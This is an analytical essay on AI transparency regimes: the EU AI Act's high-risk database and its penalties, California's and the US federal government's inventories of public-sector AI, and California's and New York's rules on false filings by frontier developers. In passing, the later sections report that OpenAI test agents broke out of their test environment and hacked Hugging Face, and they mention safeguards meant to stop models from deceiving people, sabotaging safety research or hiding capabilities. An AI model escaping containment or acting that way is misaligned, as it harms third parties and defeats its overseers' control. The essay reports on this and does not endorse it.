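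The loss is limited, because the summary would have been the provider's own unchecked account, and a cautious legal department would probably have kept it vague. National authorities can still demand the full assessment. Journalists, competitors and rejected applicants lose the most from the change because they can't.

National authorities can also no longer tell from the entries which exempted systems are on sale in their own country. The legislators seem to have overlooked a cross-reference in Article 49, which still requires providers of exempted police and border systems to supply the list of countries, although the field no longer exists.

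### Checking by market surveillance authorities

A defender of the database could reply that it was never meant to check whether filings are accurate. The Act gives that work to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. They can demand documents and inspect companies, which the staff of most registries can't do.

Article 80 deals with systems that providers have wrongly exempted. If an authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the full requirements and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If it doesn't, the provider faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified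 the system to avoid the requirements, it can fine the provider for that as well.

An authority doesn't have to act until it has a reason, and it may not get one. It "may" use the database to look for misclassified systems, but Article 80 doesn't require it to. The EU's general law on market surveillance requires authorities to check products on an adequate scale, but they set their own priorities and could meet that duty without reading any entries in the database. A provider's published grounds would have been an obvious place to find a reason, but the legislators have just removed them.

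The penalties also favor providers with doubtful cases. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine under Article 80 by correcting it in time. To fine a provider for the misclassification itself, the authority has to show why the provider misclassified the system, which is usually hard. Some providers will probably claim the exemption and wait to see if anyone objects. This is risky because making a finished product meet the full requirements could cost more than designing it to meet them from the start.

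Article 83 of the Act also lists formal failings that an authority must order a provider to put right. The list includes both failing to draw up a declaration of conformity and failing to draw it up "correctly". For the database, it includes only registration that "has not been carried out" and omits faulty registration, although the legislators evidently saw the difference between a missing document and a faulty one.

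The Commission itself enforces the rules for some systems. The amendments put its AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office can enter business premises, examine records and order a company to give it access to the system. It could therefore test very thoroughly what such a company had filed in the database.

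### Whether a false entry can lead to a fine

On a plain reading, Article 99(5) of the Act does not cover a false entry in the database. It allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower), for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or a national authority "in reply to a request". Corvane would file its entry because Article 49 requires it, without anyone asking, and the Commission runs the database.

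The 2026 amendments extended this fine to false information that companies give to the AI Office, but it still covers only replies. A company is free to ignore an informal question from the AI Office, but if it gives a misleading answer, the office can fine it under Article 99(5). That fine doesn't apply if the company makes the same statement in an entry that the law obliges it to file.

An authority can get around the gap fairly easily by writing to Corvane to ask whether the entry is correct, but only if somebody first suspects that it isn't. If Corvane confirms a false entry, it has given false information in reply to a request.

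A false entry might also be fined directly under Article 99(4), which allows up to €15 million or 3% of turnover when providers of high-risk systems breach their duties, including the duty to register. An authority could argue that a provider that enters false information has not registered, since Annex VIII requires it to provide the listed information and keep it up to date. Corvane's lawyers would answer that the legislators specified fines for incorrect information only in replies to requests, so they did not intend to punish it elsewhere. The authority seems to have the better argument when the false field is important, because a provider can hardly meet a duty to describe its system by describing something else. No court has had to decide the question.

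The argument is weaker for exempted systems, because the Act's list of providers' duties mentions only the registration of high-risk ones. If Corvane's highlighting program really is exempt but its entry is false in some other respect, the penalty depends on national law. Each EU country must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, and the rules may differ. The AI Office can more easily penalize the companies it supervises, because the amendments let it fine them for breaching any provision that applies to them.

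### When registration starts

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, just before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. They postponed three parts of the Act's chapter on these systems: the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

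The legislators did not postpone Article 49, which is in a different part of the chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 stands. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* says the registration duty "formally remains applicable". The journalist Maximilian Henning (2026) also noted in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might still have had to register by that date.

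The duty to register has had little effect so far. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that until then it has nothing to register. It also has nowhere to register yet, because the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027, as Henning reports.

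The delay also affects which systems will ever appear in the database. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole product line, so if Corvane lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without registering it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that companies have an incentive to release their riskier systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Software changes often, so many of these systems may lose their exemption within a few years, though the provider will again be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August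 2030 in any case.

### The pilot site and its "comprehensive view"

The European Commission has put a pilot version of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* online. In August 2026 it still carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". According to its home page, the database offers "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", except for some security-relevant systems that only supervisory authorities can see.

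The EU database leaves out many AI systems, including some high-risk ones. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and when the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, the estimate was that 85% would face no requirements. High-risk systems in regulated products don't go into the database, and providers of critical infrastructure systems register them with national authorities instead. Older systems with unchanged designs will also be missing, as will any system whose provider wrongly decided it isn't on the Annex III list. Companies can test high-risk systems on the public before release, and the registrations of these tests stay hidden unless the company agrees to publish them.

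Even for the systems it covers, the database won't include much information about where organisations have deployed them. A rejected applicant could learn from it that Corvane sells its tool in France and Spain, but not whether a particular supermarket used it. The home page would be more accurate if it described the database as a list of the Annex III systems that providers have chosen to declare and the public bodies that use the high-risk ones.

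### Public summaries of training data

The Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. Companies publish these summaries themselves instead of entering them in the EU database. California has a comparable law for generative AI.

The Commission issued a template for summaries of training data in July 2025. Companies name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed data and user data, and list the internet domains from which they collected the most material. For most companies, this means the top 10% of domains. One aim of the summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

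Under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether companies have met their duties to publish a summary of their training data and to have a copyright policy, but "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright compliance. This limit concerns whether the company had the right to use each work, and doesn't prevent the office from checking whether a summary is true. An official could compare the summary with the company's internal records and notice a missing dataset without looking at any individual work. The Commission can demand such records and, since August 2026, can fine companies that breach these duties, but the recital doesn't call for the comparison.

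A novelist often can't tell from the summary whether a company trained its model on her books. If the company copied them from a small website outside the top 10%, it can leave the site off the list and still fill in the template correctly. The AI Office won't look for her books in the training data either, so she would have to pursue the question herself under copyright law.

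## Omission in government inventories

Like providers in the EU, government agencies usually decide for themselves which of their systems to list. They can wrongly include a system, such as a spam filter in an inventory of high-risk AI, or omit one that belongs there. Readers can often spot a wrong inclusion from the entry itself, but they need information from outside the list to find an omission.

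Omissions are therefore the bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what a government is not doing. A legislator who reads that no state agency uses AI to help decide who gets benefits may see no need for a law about it.

### Why systems go missing

An agency may not know that it uses AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had left ID.me's AI out of its inventory. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials hadn't known the company used AI. This can easily happen with contractors, because a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology.

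An agency may also know about a system but read the definition narrowly. If its staff see a risk score as advice to a human, they may conclude that the software makes no decisions and leave it out. Some will do this honestly, and others may welcome a reading that spares them extra duties and awkward questions.

An agency may also fail to answer. When California first surveyed its agencies, six bodies sent nothing, including two state university campuses and the Secretary of State, who oversees elections.

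An agency that doesn't know what AI it uses has to search its contracts. If an agency reads the definition of AI narrowly, someone outside the agency has to decide what the definition covers. If an agency doesn't respond, officials have to follow up. California named the six bodies that didn't respond, so anyone could see that gap. But an agency that doesn't know about its AI answers "none", as does one that interprets the definition to exclude its AI, and readers can't distinguish either from an agency that has no AI.

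Legislators create further gaps by exempting whole institutions. California's law exempts the courts, the University of California and local governments, so its inventory would include little about city police departments even if every state agency reported fully and accurately.

### California's first inventory

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 302 in October 2023. The text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) requires the state's Department of Technology to conduct a "comprehensive inventory" of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or have proposed. Under the law, an automated decision system is a computational process that meets four conditions:

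- it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI
- it issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation
- its output assists or replaces human discretionary decisions
- it materially affects people.

The system is high-risk if those decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect". Such decisions include those that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law excludes some ordinary software, such as spam filters, calculators and databases.

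The word "assist" makes the definition broad. Software still assists a parole agent who looks at its score and then makes her own decision.

The legislature told the California Department of Technology to compile the inventory, and the department did so by survey, emailing instructions to 204 agencies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* asks agencies to file even if they have nothing to report and gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits. But it refers agencies that need help interpreting the law to their own lawyers, which left each agency to decide what the inventory covered.

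The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records that no agency reported a high-risk system. It gives the number of agencies that answered as 197 in one place and 198 in others. The higher figure is consistent with the six bodies the report names as missing.

Journalists at CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, knew of two systems that seemed to contradict this. The corrections department scored most prisoners' risk of reoffending, using programs that included COMPAS, which critics had called racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. Over the 2020 Christmas holidays it paused payments to 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. The department refused to say whether it still used the software,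 saying the answer could help criminals.

CalMatters also found that legislative staff had estimated that a bill to assess similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to explain if the state had no such systems. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law. "I only know what they report back up to ..." he said.

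Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, then asked for the data behind the report. As they describe in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), the department sent them one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" (for "automated decision system") and "no" for each agency.

### The second inventory

The department published its next inventory in June 2026. It had surveyed 182 agencies, of which 175 answered. It excused the other seven, mostly because another body had answered for them. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use:

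- COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to plan prisoners' rehabilitation
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and whose highest score bars prisoners from some re-entry programmes
- a parole system that recommends how to punish violations and whether to end someone's parole
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in exams at California State University
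- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays, at the same university
- the Thomson Reuters software for detecting unemployment fraud.

The department also listed an abandoned experiment in screening job applications and a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the first inventory should have included it.

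This time the department's staff checked that each submission naming a high-risk system was complete, then met with the agency that had sent it. They wanted to know whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the output materially affected anyone and in what area of life, and whether it led directly to a decision or fed into a wider review. Of the ten agencies that had named a system, four confirmed theirs and six withdrew theirs with the department's agreement.

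Most of the seven withdrawn systems do seem to have been listed by mistake. The transport department had listed two tools for traffic research, the state's institute for regenerative medicine a cybersecurity product, and a science museum a system whose automated features were turned off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal is harder to judge. The department said it withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because the system only compiles data. That may be true, but the legal definition includes both data analytics and statistical modelling, and readers have only one short paragraph of explanation.

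The question about whether an output leads directly to a decision is also a little worrying, because the law covers any output that assists a decision. An agency could infer from it that a score doesn't count if staff also consider other evidence. In practice the question doesn't seem to have narrowed the list much, since COMPAS and the fraud software both feed into wider human reviews and both stayed on the list.

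### The agencies that answered no

The other 165 agencies reported no high-risk systems, and the department's procedure had no step for checking those answers. Agencies could add a system after the deadline, but first they had to notice that they had omitted it.

Suppose that 16 of the 165 did in fact have a high-risk system, and that the department judged all ten of the others correctly:

| | Answered yes | Answered no |
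|---|---|---|
| Has a high-risk system | 4 | 16 |
| Has none | 6 | 149 |

The department interviews every agency that answered yes and removes all six wrong inclusions. This raises the share of listed agencies that belong there from 40% to 100%, but the list still names only 4 of the 20 agencies that should be on it. The department can't use the interviews to count the omissions, because they would have gone the same way if there had been no omissions or 60.

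KPBS reports that the department attributed the longer list to its more thorough evaluation, including the meetings. This can explain only part of the change, because staff met only agencies that had already named at least one system, though questions about that system might have brought up another at the same agency. Bad publicity after the first report seems a more likely reason, especially at the two departments that CalMatters had singled out.

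The withdrawals may be indirect evidence about omissions. If six of ten agencies read the definition too broadly, some of the 165 probably read it too narrowly. But agencies may have become cautious after the first report and named anything doubtful, which would leave few omissions.

Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that they think the state should have reported. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other is a model that predicts "risk" among people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for those on low incomes. The Medi-Cal model in particular sounds like statistical modelling that produces a classification, though it would also have to assist decisions about individuals to qualify for reporting. The agencies may have had good reasons for leaving both systems out, but only agencies that withdrew a system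 had to explain why.

Not every missing tool is an omission. KPBS mentions Poppy, an AI assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy. It could easily fall outside the definition, because drafting a document doesn't normally decide anything about a particular person.

The department could have tested the negative answers by comparing them with records that agencies had made for other purposes. For COMPAS, it could have checked the state's own regulations, which require the corrections department to use the tool. It could also have picked some of the 165 agencies at random and examined them closely. If it had examined 30 and found no omissions, it could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 15 of the 165 agencies had omitted anything, provided that the examination would have caught any omission.

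### Audits of the US federal inventory

In the United States, each federal agency compiles its own inventory, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, combines them. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also omits AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Common commercial products go into a separate, consolidated report, and under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify each year that such uses exist.

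The total was about 70% higher than the year before, but some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman explained that actual use hadn't changed much and that the agency had started to include research projects. The 2024 inventory had therefore greatly understated NASA's use of AI.

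GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the 2022 federal inventories with the government's instructions for compiling them and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20. Two inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. Such a comparison is good at finding blank fields and wrong inclusions, but it reveals little about missing systems, including any at the three other agencies that reported no AI.

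In the IRS audit, GAO looked for omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials responsible for systems that might be missing. Besides the omission of ID.me's AI, it found that the IRS's criminal investigators had left out several tools for gathering online information. The investigators blamed unclear instructions about commercial products and said they might also have left some tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information. They planned to add seven entries. GAO could not rule out further omissions because IRS staff had not examined thousands of contracting documents. An official who had tried keyword searches thought they would work, and the IRS already had software that could search the full text of its contracts.

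GAO also found at least one quality problem in 62 of the entries. IRS officials replied that they would rather accept partial entries than have none. If a registry rejects every form with a blank field, some busy employees will probably give up on filing, which could add to the omissions. GAO recommended better quality checks and a search of existing contracts.

Several causes seem to have delayed the first inventory from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which was published only in March 2026. FedScoop reports that the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. According to ExecutiveGov, officials believed until 2023 that they had nothing to report, and in 2024 they kept an internal list but didn't publish it. By the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a different report from the IRS audit with the same main title, nobody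 at the SBA could explain why the list hadn't been published, partly because the staff responsible had left. A senator had already noticed the gap in 2024, because the agency had spoken publicly about using AI against fraud.

Auditors need a good second list to compare with an inventory. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of 82 uses of AI were missing from the department's security records, according to MeriTalk. Anyone who had searched those records for unreported AI would have found very little, and might have wrongly concluded that the inventory was complete.

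A system can also stay in the inventory but lose the label that requires its agency to manage its risks. Under current rules, that label is "high-impact" and applies to uses where AI is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. The previous administration's test also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 kept their risk label, 32 lost it, and eight gained it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said that AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. California's law comes close to that test with the word "assist", but its agencies reported nothing in the first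 year.

### The Dutch and British registers

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, only 5% of which were in the Dutch public register.

Registration was not yet a legal duty and some of the systems were experiments, which partly excuses the gap. But the organisations named hundreds of systems when the auditors asked, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the missing entries. Because the auditors relied on the organisations' own answers, they could not find systems that an organisation had failed to recognise as AI, and the count of 433 may therefore be too low.

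In Britain, the central team's review can improve a record, but it doesn't help find a tool that a department's own official has missed. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, criticised the slow progress on the register. It had only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that departments would have to use it. The low total strongly suggested that tools were missing, but the committee had no full list to show which ones. Even well-known tools can take months to appear. DWP completed a fairness assessment of its fraud model in July 2025, five months before the model's entry went online.

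### Whether inventories correct themselves

A defender of these inventories could reply that first attempts are usually poor, and that publishing one starts a process of correction. California's experience partly supports this. Because the department published a total of zero, journalists could check that figure against what they knew. In 2025 the unemployment agency would not say whether it still used its fraud software, but a year later it filed an entry that describes the data involved and how claimants can appeal. Agencies also reported systems that CalMatters had not mentioned in 2025, such as the parole software and the two university tools, so they disclosed more than the most embarrassing examples.

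Still, the correction took about seventeen months, and outsiders did much of the work. They could do this because COMPAS was already notorious and the benefit pauses had affected over a million people. A scoring tool known only to the employees who use it would probably have stayed off the list. Later inventories can also be worse in some respects. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs published less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses of AI.

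Copeland and Glaberson argue that by starting with disclosure, the state accepts that agencies may use these systems and then builds a bureaucracy around them. Their objection is a good reason not to stop at an inventory, but legislators who want to restrict the systems would still need to know which agencies have them.

The second inventory may also be harder to correct than the first. Readers could easily take its believable count of six for the full total, whereas the first inventory's zero was implausible enough to raise questions. CalMatters is compiling its own inventory of systems in state and local government, according to Stocktonia. If it succeeds, the department could check its next survey against an independent list. The yearly reports are due to continue until 2029, and a bill described in the California Senate's *SB 719* (2026) would extend them to 2032.

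## Liability for false statements in frontier developers' filings

A government can accept companies' filings without checking them first, then punish companies whose statements turn out to be false. This is much cheaper than checking filings in advance, because officials only have to investigate statements that somebody has reason to doubt. California and New York both rely on this approach for frontier developers.

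### What developers must disclose in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties are in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, and most of them fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer's published safety framework must cover ten matters, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law lets each developer decide how to address these matters but requires it to comply with what it publishes.

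The transparency report on a new model is due by the day of release. Smaller frontier developers can leave out the risk assessments and their results, and give only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the full version for five years.

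The state also receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

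*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their practices and empowering government bodies to verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI seems closer to right. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but none of the duties in the committee's analysis requires a state body to check whether a framework or transparency report is accurate.

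### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview, but its subject matter is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim that a chatbot treats men and women equally would normally fall outside the ban.

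A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a company is still liable for a false statement that it sincerely believed without reason. But the exemption would probably cover an honest mistake like Corvane's mixed-up spreadsheet columns, so the threat of punishment wouldn't help correct it.

Penalties scale with severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. According to the committee's analysis, the late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

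*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an article on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that the ban will lead developers to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in case someone judges a statement misleading. Developers must still provide the risk summaries that the law requires, but they can keep them short and stop volunteering anything else.

On the other hand, a credible penalty for lying would make developers more like the sellers in Grossman's model, who can't lie, so readers could start to treat a missing claim as bad news. They would have to be cautious, since developers may also leave out good results because their lawyers are worried about liability.

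### New York's list of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to make two kinds of disclosure that are easy to confuse.

The first filing is a disclosure statement, submitted to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The developer gives the names it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held developer also lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years, but a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more, and many large public companies have no such owner. The developer renews the statement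 every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contacts. The list includes nothing about the safety of their models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI must file by January, and its listing will be the same as if the attack had never happened. A developer that runs no safety tests could also appear on the list if it files a statement. The office can ask for more information on the form, but the law doesn't require it to publish that information.

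The other disclosures are the safety framework and the transparency reports, both of which California also requires. False statements about the framework carry separate, larger penalties, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | Disclosure statement | Framework and transparency reports |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | How the developer manages catastrophic risk, and its assessments of each model |
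| Where readers find them | The office publishes only a list of filers | The developer's website |
| Who acts on a falsehood | The office | The attorney general |
| Penalty | $1,000 a day | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

If a developer files a false disclosure statement, the office can, after giving notice and holding a hearing, fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the information. A full year of fines would total $365,000. That is about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue of just over $500 million, and about 0.0007% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

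For names and addresses, the fine is probably high enough to deter lying, because a developer gains little by misstating where its headquarters are. It has more reason to lie about its owners, for example to hide an investor whom it doesn't want the government to ask about. According to Wiley, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a developer fails to file the statement, but the larger penalties for false statements concern the framework. A developer that wants to hide an investor would therefore risk a smaller penalty by leaving the investor out than by not filing, unless a court decided that a false statement doesn't count as a filing.

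### When a penalty should keep filers honest

The case for relying on penalties depends on four premises:

1. The filing contains statements specific enough to be false.
2. Somebody who isn't on the developer's side can find out that a statement is false.
3. The state will act on what that person finds.
4. The penalty is large enough, given the chance of being caught, to outweigh what the developer gains from the falsehood.
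5. So developers will file accurate statements even if nobody checks them in advance.

The premises work together, and if any one of them fails completely, the threat disappears. Suppose there is a probability *d* that someone discovers a falsehood, a probability *e* that the state then enforces the law, and a fine of *F*. A developer that cares only about money will lie if its gain is greater than *d* × *e* × *F*. (The chance that an official inspector would pick a given filer is a separate matter, because here the discovery may come from anyone.)

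A developer with annual revenue of $500 million could release a model a month early by falsely claiming to have completed its safety tests. If the model adds 5% to that month's revenue, the developer gains about $2.1 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the developer profits from the lie even if it is certain to be caught. If there is a 50% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of enforcement after that, the expected fine is $250,000. Under the original maximum of $10 million, it would have been $2.5 million, slightly more than the gain. A developer with ten times the revenue would gain ten times as much from the same lie, but California's maximum would stay the same, whereas the EU's fines can rise with turnover.

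This simple calculation leaves out some important deterrents. One false claim may break the law in several ways and lead to several penalties, and a developer that gets caught may also lose customers and staff. Conscience presumably also matters to at least some of those who write the filings.

Discovering false statements depends heavily on employees, who can see what outsiders can't. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its disclosure rules, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the narrower eligibility. Other employees still have some protection, because California's general labour law covers any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of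 the law. But an outside contractor who ran a developer's safety tests would not have SB 53's protection and might keep quiet.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the argument came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying dangerous models. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

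OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks that ability. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

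Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems fair, but it doesn't prove a violation. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but OpenAI hadn't changed anything if it was only explaining what its rule had always meant.

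The dispute shows how easily the first premise can fail. OpenAI wrote the rule and was the first to interpret it, and a breach of a vague promise is harder to prove than a breach of a precise one. A developer that noticed this would write its next framework more vaguely. SB 53's good-faith exemption could also protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied, if its interpretation was honest and reasonable. The exemption applies only to statements, so it couldn't excuse a failure to use the safeguards.

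The second premise held up better, at least in part. The Midas Project made its accusation within about a week of the release by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. But it couldn't establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, the central question in the dispute.

Nobody outside the attorney general's office can judge the third premise yet. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

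In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, this time citing a clearer rule. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document showed how its practices fitted regulators' requirements.

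This defence is weaker than the one in February. If OpenAI didn't assign the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, it seems to have left out results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. It could argue that its assessments under the Preparedness Framework served the same purpose, but the Midas Project says they don't include loss of control. Still, OpenAI is accused of leaving out information, which isn't necessarily lying, so the state would probably have to rely on the duties to publish and to follow the framework instead of the ban on false statements.

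### Training-data summaries and xAI's challenge

Vagueness is an even bigger problem under another Californian law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which also took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post information about their training data online. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a federal court that described the main requirement as a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. These include the data's source and size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information.

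AB 2013 lets a developer give the amount of data as a general range. The developer could probably write that it used billions of documents, mostly from public websites and some under copyright. A novelist looking for her books would learn even less from this than from the EU's summaries, which at least name the main internet domains. The statement would be hard to prove false, because many different datasets would fit it. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue over a false summary under its general unfair competition law.

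Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to block AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the US Constitution's First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which supports the law, says xAI argues that information about its data is a trade secret.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker, in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, points out that he ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. The company appealed, and in July CAIDP expected an opinion by the end of the year. The Knight Institute,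 a free-speech organisation, defends disclosure. Its brief to the appeals court, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more information about these systems and that the companies that build them control access to it.

If the court hearing the appeal decides that the state can't force a developer to describe its training data, developers will probably use the same reasoning against other compulsory disclosures. Penalties for false filings work only if the state can require companies to file.

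### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He accuses the company of misleading the public, but doesn't appear to accuse it of a false filing under SB 53. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, Vinyas (2026) lists false or misleading public statements about the safety of OpenAI's models among the claims, and doesn't mention SB 53.

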